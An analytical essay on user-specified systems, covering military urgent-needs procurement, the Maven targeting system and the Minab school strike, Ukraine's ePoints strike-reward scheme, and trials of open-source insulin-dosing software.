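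A system for finding bombs at base entrances shows why a written request may not be enough. Each base had its own arrangement of vehicle and pedestrian gates, so the team had to survey the sites. Officials then reduced the original requirement, which meant changing the contracts, and delivery took 27 months.

One software project gave analysts access to data held in different intelligence systems. The analysts could describe what they wanted to see, but they couldn't authorize their own access to it. The project took 28 months, including 21 after the contract was signed, because its managers had to explain the software to the agency that ran the network and settle how to share the data.

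Units rotated in and out of the theatre, so the people who received a product were sometimes not the ones who had asked for it. Officials for 15 of the 45 projects said that this rotation caused difficulties. They contacted incoming commanders before deployment and sometimes offered training. A request might describe one unit's problem very well, but its replacement could have different habits, skills and priorities. The requesting unit's closeness to the problem is therefore an advantage only while that unit, or at least the same problem, is still there.

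### The missing comparison

None of the audits can show whether units specify better than designers would, because nobody tracked comparable requests written by designers. A fair comparison would have units specify products for some problems and engineers for similar ones, then judge all the products by the same standard. Normal procurement is a poor substitute because it includes ships and aircraft that take decades to develop, while the urgent process favoured products deliverable within two years.

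Counting casualties wouldn't settle the question either, because deaths from roadside bombs could fall if a detector worked, if troops changed their routes or if the enemy moved elsewhere. The audits are much better evidence about the steps between a request and a product, where many of the failures they found occurred.

### After the 2025 reform

In 2012, the Joint Staff brought urgent joint requests into the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), its main system for setting requirements. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy ordered the Pentagon on 20 August 2025 to abolish JCIDS within 120 days. Critics had long considered the system slow and bureaucratic.

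The reform returns the job of setting requirements to the individual services. A council of their deputy chiefs must now rank the main operational problems facing the joint force each year. A new board will study some of these problems, advise programmes and recommend funding for promising solutions. The Department of War's memo *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* lists aims that include identifying the most important needs and their solutions faster, and involving industry earlier and more rigorously.

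Starting with problems fits the advice that Army and Marine Corps officials gave GAO. But the reform mostly moves authority between headquarters, and involving industry earlier also gives designers more influence. A yearly ranking is too slow for a unit that is losing vehicles this month. Such a unit could previously use its own service's urgent process, which had rules separate from those of JCIDS. It is less clear who should now validate an urgent need that several services share.

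A faster process would help with requests like the one for X-ray vans, which took months to fund, but it would not have saved Angel Fire. The sponsor already knew what the troops wanted and that the aircraft couldn't provide it at night.

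## Case reports of military systems shaped by their operators

The troops who asked for Angel Fire never got cameras that worked at night. Soldiers in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps did get improvements to the Maven Smart System, software that helps them find and strike targets. When they noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, and together they soon improved it. Probasco (2024) describes this episode in *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study of how the corps and at least 21 companies developed the system.

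Maven is an AI-based decision-support system that makes suggestions and organises the work while people make the decisions. It collects images and other data from satellites and sensors, and its algorithms mark objects that may be targets. Soldiers choose among these, and the software sends each request to fire up the chain of command for approval and then to a unit that can carry it out. Analysts can also record the damage in it.

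The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort through drone footage (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Army initially assigned a military intelligence brigade to it, so artillery crews were not the first intended users. The project's leader, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted to connect intelligence more closely with operations. He found a partner in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the 18th Airborne Corps, and the project changed direction. The change took money away from work that intelligence officials had planned, and Probasco reports friction between the two communities. Both had a claim to be the users, so a rule that users should decide would not have settled the matter.

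### Goals for the next 90 days

O'Callaghan set goals for the developers where a normal programme would have fixed requirements. A requirement might prescribe a particular map display, for example, while a goal might be to get an approved target to a gun crew sooner. The work ran in 90-day cycles:

1. The corps set its goals for the cycle.
2. Companies developed software to meet them. Sometimes several worked on the same task in competition.
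3. Soldiers tried the software in an exercise. The main series, called Scarlet Dragon, began with basic simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets.
4. Soldiers and developers used what they had learned to improve the software and choose the next goals.

During exercises, company engineers worked beside the soldiers, teaching them to use the system and collecting complaints. Some engineers from Palantir, which supplied Maven's interface, also joined the corps on deployments abroad. The contractor managing the project could quickly add a company or drop one whose software wasn't helping. Under the urgent-needs process, by contrast, units often had nobody to tell when they disliked a product.

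The soldiers could also protect themselves without waiting for the next version. Some switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy falling, whereas a chatbot user who gives a thumbs-down has to hope that a later model will be better.

The cycle worked well for faults that soldiers could notice. If software marks a lorry as a tank, someone looking at the image can object. But soldiers are much less likely to notice that a building's entry in a database is ten years old. An exercise will reveal such an error only if its organisers think to include an example.

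### Twenty people and two thousand

Using Maven, a cell of about 20 people in the corps showed that it could match a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco notes that many people regard the Iraq cell as the most efficient in American military history.

Even if Maven deserves only part of the credit, this is a large saving. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because one cell was fighting a war while the other was training, and Probasco deliberately omitted operational details and doesn't give either cell's speed or error rate. The figure of 20 also excludes the companies' engineers, and sensors had improved a lot since 2003. No one built a version of Maven without the soldiers' help, so the result can't show how much of the saving came from letting them shape it.

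General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps and later US Central Command, judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. This was a better test than whether the developers finished each planned feature on time, since a feature can be delivered on time and still be useless. It also let the team abandon a plan that wasn't working. But efficiency is a proxy, and the soldiers and developers had little reason to work on anything it didn't measure.

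Army leaders hoped that Maven would eventually allow firing units to make 1,000 good decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each person would have

$$\frac{20 \times 3600}{1000} = 72 \text{ seconds}$$

per decision. Rejecting a target counts as a decision, so the goal doesn't simply reward firing more often. Still, 72 seconds is enough to look at a picture and not nearly enough to find out whether the picture is out of date.

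Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees could explain how the work was done, but most had helped to do it and so were not independent judges of it. They did mention problems, including companies that lost money on the project and a soldier who initially described the software in obscene terms. The study is strong evidence that close contact with developers got soldiers' complaints fixed, but much weaker evidence that the finished system made good decisions, which Probasco did not set out to measure.

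### From one corps to the whole military

In 2024, Maven still depended partly on temporary funding. Dataconomy reports that a 9 March 2026 memo from Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September, which would give it stable funding. The memo also moved oversight to the Pentagon's main AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts. The Marine Corps expanded its licences from 1 October and now requires Marines to file situation reports through an app inside Maven, according to DefenseScoop's *Maven Smart System* page.

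Stable funding should help companies that had been working at their own risk. But a system that one corps helped design now has to suit many people who had no part in designing it. In *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), Major Jeffrey Wilson of the Army's V Corps says that AI tools need definitions and data that reflect how a unit actually works, and that without them the results may be inconsistent or impossible to act on. The 18th Airborne Corps had years of 90-day cycles to fit the system to its work. A unit that only receives an account may need some of the same help.

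Designers can also refuse what users ask for. In late 2024, the Pentagon added Anthropic's Claude to Maven, which helped commanders produce and rank lists of targets. Klare reports that the government later barred Anthropic from military work because it would not work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and recruited OpenAI and other companies to replace it. A single company's limits therefore constrain a customer this powerful only until a competitor agrees to do the work.

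### The strike on the school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in the first 38 days.

The first day's strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The site had once belonged to a military base, and American records still listed it as one.

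Early reports mostly cleared AI of blame. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the bombing, who said the site had probably come from a target list that people had compiled over decades. The military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, and this was a fixed one. Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the mistake, because satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

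The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on reporting by the *Los Angeles Times*, says that an analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019, but in a tool that did not connect to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry.

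Later reports give Maven a larger role in the strike. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) says Pentagon investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite images and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site as a target and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site beforehand, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

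These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have handled a false record exactly as its developers intended, while its users assumed that someone or something had checked the record. The later sources had taken part in the internal review, so they probably knew more than the people who spoke in March. But they were anonymous, and the Pentagon had not published the review's findings by 26 November.

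No public evidence shows that who specified Maven affected the Minab strike, so it would be unfair to count the strike as a failure of user specification. The old database would have been just as wrong if Palantir had designed all of Maven alone, and the soldiers who improved Maven's algorithms in training had no known role in choosing this target.

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reports. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in the intelligence. If both statements are accurate, the staff were relying on a feature that Palantir did not think it had promised. People seldom request a feature they believe they already have, so more contact between users and designers would help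 only if someone raised the subject.

### What a speed objective leaves out

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent such harm, so they don't get them. Lewis was speaking about militaries in general and didn't say what the 18th Airborne Corps had requested. The Scarlet Dragon exercises did include a step for narrowing the list to lawful targets. But his general point is plausible, because soldiers experience a slow targeting system every day, while the civilians who would benefit most from a check on old records can't attend an exercise or send a request.

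Suppose a force strikes $N$ listed targets. If a share $e$ of the records is wrong and reviewers catch a share $c$ of the wrong ones, the expected number of mistaken strikes is

$$N \times e \times (1-c).$$

Suppose there are 1,000 targets ($N$), 1% of the records are wrong ($e$), and reviewers catch 90% of the errors ($c$). The result is one mistaken strike. If the reviewers have to hurry and catch only half of the errors, there are five. These numbers are invented and are not estimates of the real rates in Iran, but they show why faster targeting can look like pure progress to the people measuring it, who see $N$ rise each hour but may never find out $e$ or $c$.

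Speed doesn't have to make things worse. If the force used some of the time it saved to check records more carefully, and caught 99% of the errors, it would make one mistaken strike for every 10,000 targets. Twenty people could do the old cell's work while a few hundred others looked for schools. In practice, the saved time doesn't seem to go to checking. Noah Sylvia, an AI specialist at the British defence think tank RUSI, says in its *AI at war in Iran* (2026) that the faster tempo put commanders under more pressure to create targets quickly.

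Speed can also save lives directly. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* cites an Air Force general who credited AI with cutting the time needed to warn aircrews of threats from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. An earlier warning gives a crew more time to move away. But a strike can't be undone, so an objective that works well for warnings may work badly for targeting, even within the same software.

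Fast targeting didn't necessarily bring the war closer to an end, either. By July, the head of Central Command was reportedly telling officials that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. If so, the mistake was made by those leaders rather than by any soldier or software company. Maven's users can reasonably ask for a quicker way to strike a target even if other people decide whether striking it will help.

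A force could correct for some of these omissions by checking its results. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published on the international law blog *Opinio Juris*, argues that even if AI did not create the bad intelligence behind a strike, it can amplify failures that were already there. Testing this would require comparing strikes that used AI with strikes that didn't. But *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (Airwars, 2026) reports that a military spokesperson said in March that there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI. Without records of which strikes used AI, the military can measure how much faster Maven is but not whether it makes more mistakes.

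### Ukraine's points for strikes

Ukraine gives its soldiers a different kind of influence. Under the Army of Drones Bonus scheme, usually called ePoints, military units earn points for strikes they can prove. They can spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic-warfare equipment in Brave1 Market, an online government shop.

The system's users control only part of it:

| Decision | Who makes it |
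|---|---|
| Which results earn points, and how many | The Ministry of Defence |
| Which products are on sale | The government, from equipment tested in combat |
| Whether a strike counts | The government, after checking video |
| What to buy with the points | The unit |

A points table is much like a reward function, except that here designers wrote it and it trains the users. If ePoints leads units to chase short-term results, that is evidence about the ministry's specification, but not much evidence about the soldiers' choices of equipment.

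Drone crews are well placed to make those choices because they soon find out whether a new model loses its signal, and they suffer if the model is no good. Each crew also has a limited number of points, so buying one thing means going without another. Units gave up almost nothing by sending an urgent request to the Pentagon, which may help explain why they asked for so much. Points work a little like the prices that Hayek thought people on the spot needed to guide them, although here a ministry sets half of the price list.

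However, a crew can only choose from the drones on sale. Picking the best of them is easier than specifying a new one, but manufacturers can't learn from that choice why the others were unpopular.

### How large the scheme has become

Ukrainian units ordered more than 181,000 items, worth about 14 billion hryvnia, through the e-Points system between the start of 2026 and that spring, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's "points-for-kills" procurement system has delivered 181,000 items to the front* (2026). Roughly 95% of Ukraine's drone units use the system. All orders so far total more than 20 billion hryvnia, according to *Updated e-Points system* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

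These figures show that units find the shop useful, but not that the equipment is better than what the ministry would have sent. A unit with points has every reason to spend them. To measure the value of choice, the ministry could give similar units equipment of equal cost, let only some of them choose it, and compare the results, though such a trial would be hard to justify during a war.

The scheme favors units in busy sectors. If two equally skilled crews hold different parts of the front and one sees ten times as many Russian vehicles, that crew earns more points, buys more drones and can then earn still more. That may be sensible if the fighting stays where it is, but if the Russians then attack the quiet sector, the crew there will have fewer drones despite being equally skilled. Normal supplies limit this problem because they continue alongside the scheme, so a unit that earns few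 points still gets equipment.

### Changing the values

The ministry adjusts the points as the war changes. *Ukraine turns war into a video game*, a *Washington Post* report in the Philadelphia Inquirer, says the values are classified, although the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wrote in 2025 that an infantryman was worth 12 points. That autumn, officials doubled the points for killing or badly wounding a soldier. The head of the agency that invented the scheme said this was because Russia had pulled its vehicles back from the front and was relying on small groups of infantry. Enemy drone pilots are now worth twice as many points as infantrymen.

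A points table is easy to update because the ministry doesn't have to retrain an AI model or sign a new contract. This is a strength because, in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can keep benefiting from an incomplete objective if they update it often enough.

It is harder to tell whether the new values changed what units did. Ukraine reported about 35,000 Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in December 2025 and slightly more in March 2026. The *Inquirer* attributes the heavy losses partly to the higher points, but also mentions Russia's massed attacks and the lack of leaf cover in winter. Every unit got the new values, so there is no comparison group.

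Even an accurate count of casualties is only a proxy for what Ukraine wants. President Volodymyr Zelensky said in January that about 50,000 Russian losses a month would be the "optimal level", because Russia could not replace them. Emil Kastehelmi, a military analyst in Finland, points out that Ukraine's figures combine the dead with the wounded, some of whom may return to the fight. Another analyst, Michael Kofman, thinks that killing infantry won't be enough to win, and that Ukraine also needs better coordination between its drone brigades and corps and more strikes well behind the front. Points can reward strikes at any distance, but coordination is hard to reward because it is difficult to film.

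### Gaming and unrewarded work

Each claim needs at least two supporting videos. In one example, a camera on the attacking drone showed a soldier trying to run, and a second drone later filmed the body. The ministry keeps the recordings in DELTA, its battlefield management system. Drones struck almost 820,000 targets in 2025, and the President of Ukraine (2026) said every strike was recorded.

The videos make it hard to invent a strike, but a unit could still game the scheme with real ones. Hypothetically, it might attack an easy target worth many points and leave a more dangerous one worth fewer. Two units might claim the same vehicle, or one might hit a vehicle that no longer worked. The official figures count the strikes that passed. The number of claims that checkers rejected, and their reasons, would be much better evidence about cheating. The *Post* could not independently confirm the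 videos it saw.

Another concern is that units will put less effort into valuable work that earns no bonus, such as repairing a radio or training a new pilot, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask result predicts. The published totals don't cover this work, so they don't show whether units are neglecting it. Soldiers still have strong reasons to do it, since they may be the next to need the radio. Because units get normal supplies whatever their score, the scheme is closer to a wage with a bonus than to pay by results alone.

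The ministry keeps adding to the list of activities that earn points. The list first covered drone strikes, and later also reconnaissance and work with ground robots. In 2026 the ministry added snipers, army aviation and the mobile teams that shoot down attack drones. Zelensky had said in January that interceptions of these drones must increase significantly, so officials apparently thought points would help. This fits the theory that units concentrate on whatever earns points, but a ministry might also extend a popular scheme without having seen units neglect other work.

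A new bonus for innovative uses of drones and robots could encourage crews to try tactics that might fail. Innovation is also harder to judge than destruction, because a video can show that a vehicle exploded but not that the method was new. Some crews may learn to describe ordinary attacks as innovations.

The scheme also affects AI models, because Ukraine trains them on its database of verified strikes. If most of the examples are successful attacks on targets worth many points, the models will be trained on fewer failures and fewer examples of everything else. Cursor lost similar evidence of failure when it discarded its coding agent's broken tool calls. Ukraine could reduce the problem by also recording missed shots and giving units a reason to submit them.

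### Tools that soldiers build themselves

Some American soldiers now build their own AI tools instead of going through developers. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* describes an intelligence battalion at Fort Bragg whose chief maintenance officer, Warrant Officer Charles Davis, had never used Maven before 2025. He used it to build tools that combine records of the battalion's people, equipment and property. Commanders can see at a glance how ready the unit is to deploy, which is useful because the division must be able to leave for anywhere in the world within 18 hours.

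Davis knew the problem and could build the solution, so nobody had to explain the unit's paperwork to a software company. Staff can check the tool's list of lorries against the lorries in the car park. The unit says the tools save a lot of dull work, and its brigade has started to use them, though no one has published a measurement of the time saved. Putting all this information in one place could also help an enemy who stole it.

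Another soldier built VECTOR, which was supposed to use old promotion data to help people prepare for the boards that evaluate them. The Army took it offline for a compliance review. Officials said it did not have access to the sensitive historical data it was said to use. A soldier using it would have struggled to discover this, because plausible advice looks much the same with or without real data behind it.

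Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, called the review brief and routine, and still praises VECTOR as the kind of innovation the Army wants. He compares the Army's approach to a playground with a fence and cameras, where soldiers can experiment and staff catch most of the mistakes. Staff have caught people trying to do intelligence work on platforms that weren't ready for it.

Garciga's biggest difficulty is finding duplicated work in a force of more than a million people. A maintenance officer at another base, for example, may be building the same list of lorries. V Corps has the same problem on a smaller scale, and has built a tool to track what its units are doing with AI so that they can share what works.

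## Clinical trials and observational studies of user-specified systems in healthcare

People with type 1 diabetes have built software that sets their own insulin doses, and researchers have tested it in randomised trials. These trials provide a comparison group, which was missing from the military cases, such as the lorry-tracking tool that the maintenance officer at Fort Bragg built.

The software consists of control algorithms, not language models. It calculates each dose from rules that anyone can read, and it doesn't learn from ratings. The trials provide good evidence on whether users can write a sound specification, but almost none on training a chatbot with thumbs-up ratings.

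### What patients wanted

In type 1 diabetes, the pancreas makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages the body over time, and too much can kill. Patients make dozens of potentially life-and-death treatment decisions every day, according to O'Donnell and Quigley (2026) in *Transformations in Diabetes Care*. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and a pump delivers insulin through a small tube. For years, patients had to read the sensor and adjust the pump themselves, including in the middle of the night.

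Manufacturers also restricted the sensor's readings to their own displays, so a parent at work couldn't check a child's glucose. Patients and relatives with technical skills got round this with Nightscout, a program that sends the readings to any device the family chooses. In 2013 Dana Lewis, who has diabetes, and her partner Scott Leibrand connected the sensor to the pump through an algorithm. They later published the code, and others developed versions for Android phones (AndroidAPS) and iPhones (Loop). *From digital health to learning health systems* quotes Lewis as having "no medical or technology background whatsoever", and suggests that she didn't need formal training in design because she knew from experience what the system had to do.

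*Why #WeAreNotWaiting* (Braune, Gajewska et al., 2021) surveyed 897 users and parents of users in 35 countries. Nearly all wanted better glucose control, but 72% of the adults also wanted better sleep, and 94% of the parents wanted better sleep for themselves. About 71% of the adults said no commercial system was available in their country, and 63% said commercial systems didn't suit their needs. One respondent complained that manufacturers fixed the glucose target at an unambitious level and were "more concerned with legal liability" than with what the user wanted.

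That complaint is partly unfair to the manufacturers, who have to choose a glucose target that is safe for thousands of people, while a patient who sets a lower target only for themselves can watch what happens. Still, sleep is a good example of something a designer could easily leave out, because it doesn't appear in a glucose reading.

### From a glucose reading to a dose

Lum, Bailey and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, explain how Loop works:

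1. The sensor sends a glucose reading to the phone.
2. The app predicts where glucose is heading, based on the insulin already delivered and the carbohydrates the user has entered.
3. It compares the prediction with the user's target and tells the pump to raise or lower its background flow of insulin.
4. It repeats this with new readings, so it can correct an earlier mistake.

The central calculation is fairly simple. Let $G$ be the current glucose level, $C$ the grams of carbohydrate still to be absorbed and $I$ the units of insulin still active. The user also supplies two personal settings: $S$, the amount by which one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and $R$, the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers. Leaving out the timing, the prediction is

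$$\hat{G} = G + S\left(\frac{C}{R} - I\right).$$

Suppose glucose is 150 mg/dL, $S$ is 50, $R$ is 10, and the user has 20 grams of carbohydrate still to absorb and one unit of active insulin. Loop predicts a level of $150 + 50(2 - 1) = 200$. If the target is 100, the user is two units short, so Loop increases the insulin flow. With four units active, the prediction would be a dangerously low 50, and Loop would cut the flow. Loop also adjusts its prediction for the recent trend in glucose and the error in its latest predictions.

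A small group of users wrote this system's rules, and each user sets the target and their personal numbers. Users also have to tell the app about meals, which is why engineers call the system hybrid.

### Three randomised trials

Researchers usually judge these systems by time in range, the share of the day when glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL. The largest of the three trials, CREATE, tested a version of AndroidAPS for 24 weeks (Burnside, Lewis and colleagues, 2022, *Open-Source Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 1 Diabetes*). In a smaller trial by Nanayakkara and colleagues, each participant used AndroidAPS for four weeks and an ordinary pump for another four (reported by Wilkinson and de Bock, 2023, in *Analysis of “Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System”*). Ma, Xu and colleagues tested a related algorithm on surgical patients at a hospital in Wuhan (2026,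 *Efficacy and Safety of Open-Source Hybrid Closed-Loop Automated Insulin Delivery*).

| Trial | Participants | Comparison treatment | In range with open-source system | In range with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREATE | 97 children and adults with type 1 diabetes | Pump and sensor, not connected | 71.2% | 54.5% |
| Crossover trial | 20 adults with type 1 diabetes | Pump without a sensor | 76.6% | 58.0% |
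| Surgical trial | 49 adults with other types of diabetes | Pump with doses set by staff | 76.4% | 61.2% |

In CREATE, the open-source group started with 61.2% of time in the target glucose range and the control group with 57.7%. After adjustment, the open-source group spent 14 percentage points more time in range than the control group (95% confidence interval 9.2 to 18.8), or about 3 hours and 21 minutes more a day. Children and adults benefited about equally. Neither group had a case of severe hypoglycaemia (glucose so low that the person needs help) or diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous result of too little insulin). Two people in the open-source group withdrew because their devices kept losing connection with each other.

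Lewis, a designer of the original system, helped to test it. That is a reason for some caution, but the sensor recorded the main outcome, and researchers' expectations cannot easily influence a sensor's readings.

Participants in the crossover trial had no continuous sensor while using the ordinary pump, so some of the 19-point gap may have come from being able to see their glucose levels rather than from the algorithm.

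In the surgical trial, both groups had the same devices. Nurses attached the equipment and gave the insulin for meals, and doctors chose each patient's target, so the patients specified nothing. The software couldn't raise the background insulin flow above three times its preset rate, and it stopped the pump when glucose fell below about 80 mg/dL. The trial therefore shows that rules which people with type 1 diabetes wrote for themselves can also work for very different patients under professional supervision. The pilot lasted at most 14 days per patient, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it was too small to detect rare but serious harm. Three people in the open-source group and one in the control group dropped out because of device problems.

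### Users against manufacturers

All three trials compare automatic dosing with manual dosing, so a manufacturer's system would probably have beaten those control groups too. *Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* (Nallicheri, Mahoney and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of Control-IQ, a commercial system, in which time in range rose from 61% to 71%, almost exactly the same rise as in CREATE.

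Only two direct comparisons of do-it-yourself and commercial systems are available, and both looked back at patients who had already chosen a system. *A scoping review of Do-It-Yourself Automated Insulin Delivery system (DIY AID) use* includes a British study in which 30 people with do-it-yourself systems spent 78.5% of their time with glucose in the target range, compared with 68.2% for 38 people using Medtronic's 670G. The 670G was the first commercial system of this kind, and people willing to build their own may also have managed their diabetes more closely.

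*Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 young Canadians on open-source systems with 55 on a newer commercial one. After six months, the two groups spent 64.3% and 64.7% of their time in the target glucose range. The true difference could plausibly be up to about four percentage points in favour of either system, so a large advantage is unlikely. One person in each group had severe hypoglycaemia.

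A clinic had built and supported the open-source systems, so families didn't need to be good with computers, which makes this comparison more useful than the British one. But by 18 months, only 30 of the open-source users still had data on time in range, and nobody knows how the others were doing.

The gains had also mostly disappeared by 18 months. Time in range in the open-source group was 61.4% at the start and 62.1% after 18 months, a much smaller improvement than in CREATE. Hejla and colleagues suggest that people may get more attention and training when they start a new system, which could explain the early gains. The gains faded in the commercial group too, so the decline isn't specific to user-designed systems.

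The evidence suggests that patients specified a system about as good as the manufacturers', and did so years earlier. That is impressive for volunteers, but it doesn't show that users are better designers.

### Who chose to use Loop

Lum and colleagues followed 558 people in the United States who had recently started using Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73% over six months. The improvement appeared on the first day and was larger at night, when time in range rose from 66% to 76%, than during the day, when it rose from 67% to 72%. This fits what users had asked for, although the researchers measured glucose, not sleep.

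The study had no control group, and the participants were not typical patients. About 70% of those who gave their income lived in households earning at least $100,000 a year, and 86% had a university degree or, for children, a parent with one. Their diabetes was already well controlled on average. Another 241 people enrolled but did not qualify for the analysis, nearly always because they supplied too little data. If some of them had struggled with Loop and given up, the average would look better than it should.

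Severe hypoglycaemia fell even more sharply, from 181 episodes per 100 person-years to 18.7, but this result is less reliable than the glucose data. The first figure relies on participants' memories of the previous three months, while the researchers checked later episodes against a strict definition. Some people may also have started using Loop because they had just had a bad few months, and would have improved anyway.

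Self-reports can exaggerate the benefits further. Respondents to Braune and colleagues' survey said their time in range had risen from 63% to 80%, almost three times the gain Lum and colleagues recorded. The two groups differed, so the gap doesn't prove exaggeration, but people who volunteer for a survey about a system they built are likely to be those pleased with it.

According to The Hospitalist, most participants in CREATE had never used an automated system, and the trial assigned the systems at random. The benefits are therefore not limited to enthusiasts who would have done well with any treatment. But CREATE can't show what would happen to people who would never join a trial.

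### Why this case suits users

A bad setting in Loop shows up as a bad glucose reading within hours, so users don't have to judge a dose by how it felt. They usually bear the harm themselves if the dose was wrong. In theory, user specification should work under these conditions. Optimisation pressure is also weak, because the app adjusts one pump according to a few rules and doesn't search through thousands of strategies to satisfy the user.

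Parents are a partial exception because they specify what the system should do for their child. A parent's wish for unbroken sleep is usually compatible with the child's need for stable glucose, but not always.

Time in range is a proxy too. A reading of 190 counts the same as one of 350, and a system could score well while causing brief but dangerous lows, so researchers count the lows separately. They also assume that better readings now will mean fewer complications decades later, which a 24-week trial cannot test.

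The other advantage is that anyone can inspect the code. O'Donnell and Quigley describe a dispute over iAPS, a popular open-source system. Some users thought its lead developer was releasing updates without enough testing or outside review, so about 50 volunteers took some of the code and started a separate project called Trio. Customers of an ordinary manufacturer can't do that. Most patients can't judge the code, though, and have to trust the few who can. O'Donnell belongs to the movement, so the account has useful detail but isn't very detached.

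### What the users left out

A system designed by users can still fail to meet some users' needs. For *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle* (2022), Mewes, Wäldchen and colleagues interviewed 12 women who used open-source systems. All felt safer than before, but they still had to adjust their treatment by hand as their need for insulin changed over the menstrual cycle.

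Some users worked around this by entering false data. One woman entered "fake carbs", food she hadn't eaten, to make the software deliver more insulin. With the settings in the earlier example, entering 10 grams of fake carbohydrate raises the predicted glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the app delivers another unit. This may be the right dose, but it leaves the app with a false record of what she ate. Another woman recorded the start of her period in a field meant for the age of the insulin.

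Closeness to the problem helped the women see exactly what was missing, but it hadn't guaranteed that whoever wrote the rules would know it too. The users who specify a system are often a small share of the people who will use it, and about 44% of open-source users are women. Because the systems are adjustable, these women could at least work around the gap while they waited for someone to fill it.

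### Regulators and doctors arrive

In 2019 the FDA, the US medical device regulator, warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices. The Los Angeles Times' *A diabetes patient hurt by a do-it-yourself pancreas prompts an FDA warning* (2019) reports that the warning followed an accidental insulin overdose, which the patient survived. Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Safety Communication* (2019) adds that the patient had used an unauthorised algorithm to convert the sensor's signal into a glucose value. Even a sound dosing formula can cause an overdose if the glucose value it uses is wrong. Each part of a home-made system may be approved, but before CREATE hardly any proper trials had tested the parts together.

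The accident is a reason for somebody to check the connections between parts that different people designed. Injecting insulin by hand also leads to overdoses, though, and one accident among thousands of users doesn't show that the systems were more dangerous than that.

The non-profit Tidepool took on that job for Loop. Its head told T1D Exchange that Tidepool brought the community's code into a quality system that met the regulator's requirements. In January 2023 the FDA cleared the result, Tidepool Loop, for people aged six and over. It requires a prescription and works only with compatible devices, according to the American College of Physicians' *FDA clears marketing of mobile app for automated insulin dosing* (2023). A new pump called Twiist was the first to use it. Established pump makers declined to join, so the open system many patients had hoped for remains limited.

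This closely resembles von Hippel's account of lead users, who solve a problem before manufacturers do. The patients worked out what was needed and made it work, and an organisation with lawyers and testers turned it into a product that doctors could prescribe. The patients' work may also have led manufacturers to release their own systems sooner.

Doctors were slower to accept open-source systems. Wilkinson and de Bock cite a survey in which only 9% of diabetes professionals would bring up these systems with a patient, but 47% would consider using one if they had type 1 diabetes themselves. The difference is understandable, because a doctor who recommends an unapproved device may be blamed if it harms the patient, whereas one who uses it accepts only a personal risk. De Bock, who helped run CREATE, argues that doctors should support motivated patients who accept that risk. American and European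 diabetes associations now recommend supporting patients who choose these systems.

Outside support has become more important as the number of users has grown past 10,000. Even users who write good specifications need someone to keep the software working, and some of the volunteers who maintain it have burned out or left for industry. Device makers are also tightening security, which protects patients' data but could lock out the software patients rely on.

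### Tools shaped by clinicians

When a doctor or nurse specifies a tool, they notice at once if it wastes their time, but the patient is the one harmed if it leaves out an allergy. A study that measures only whether staff like the tool therefore misses its effect on patients, which matters more.

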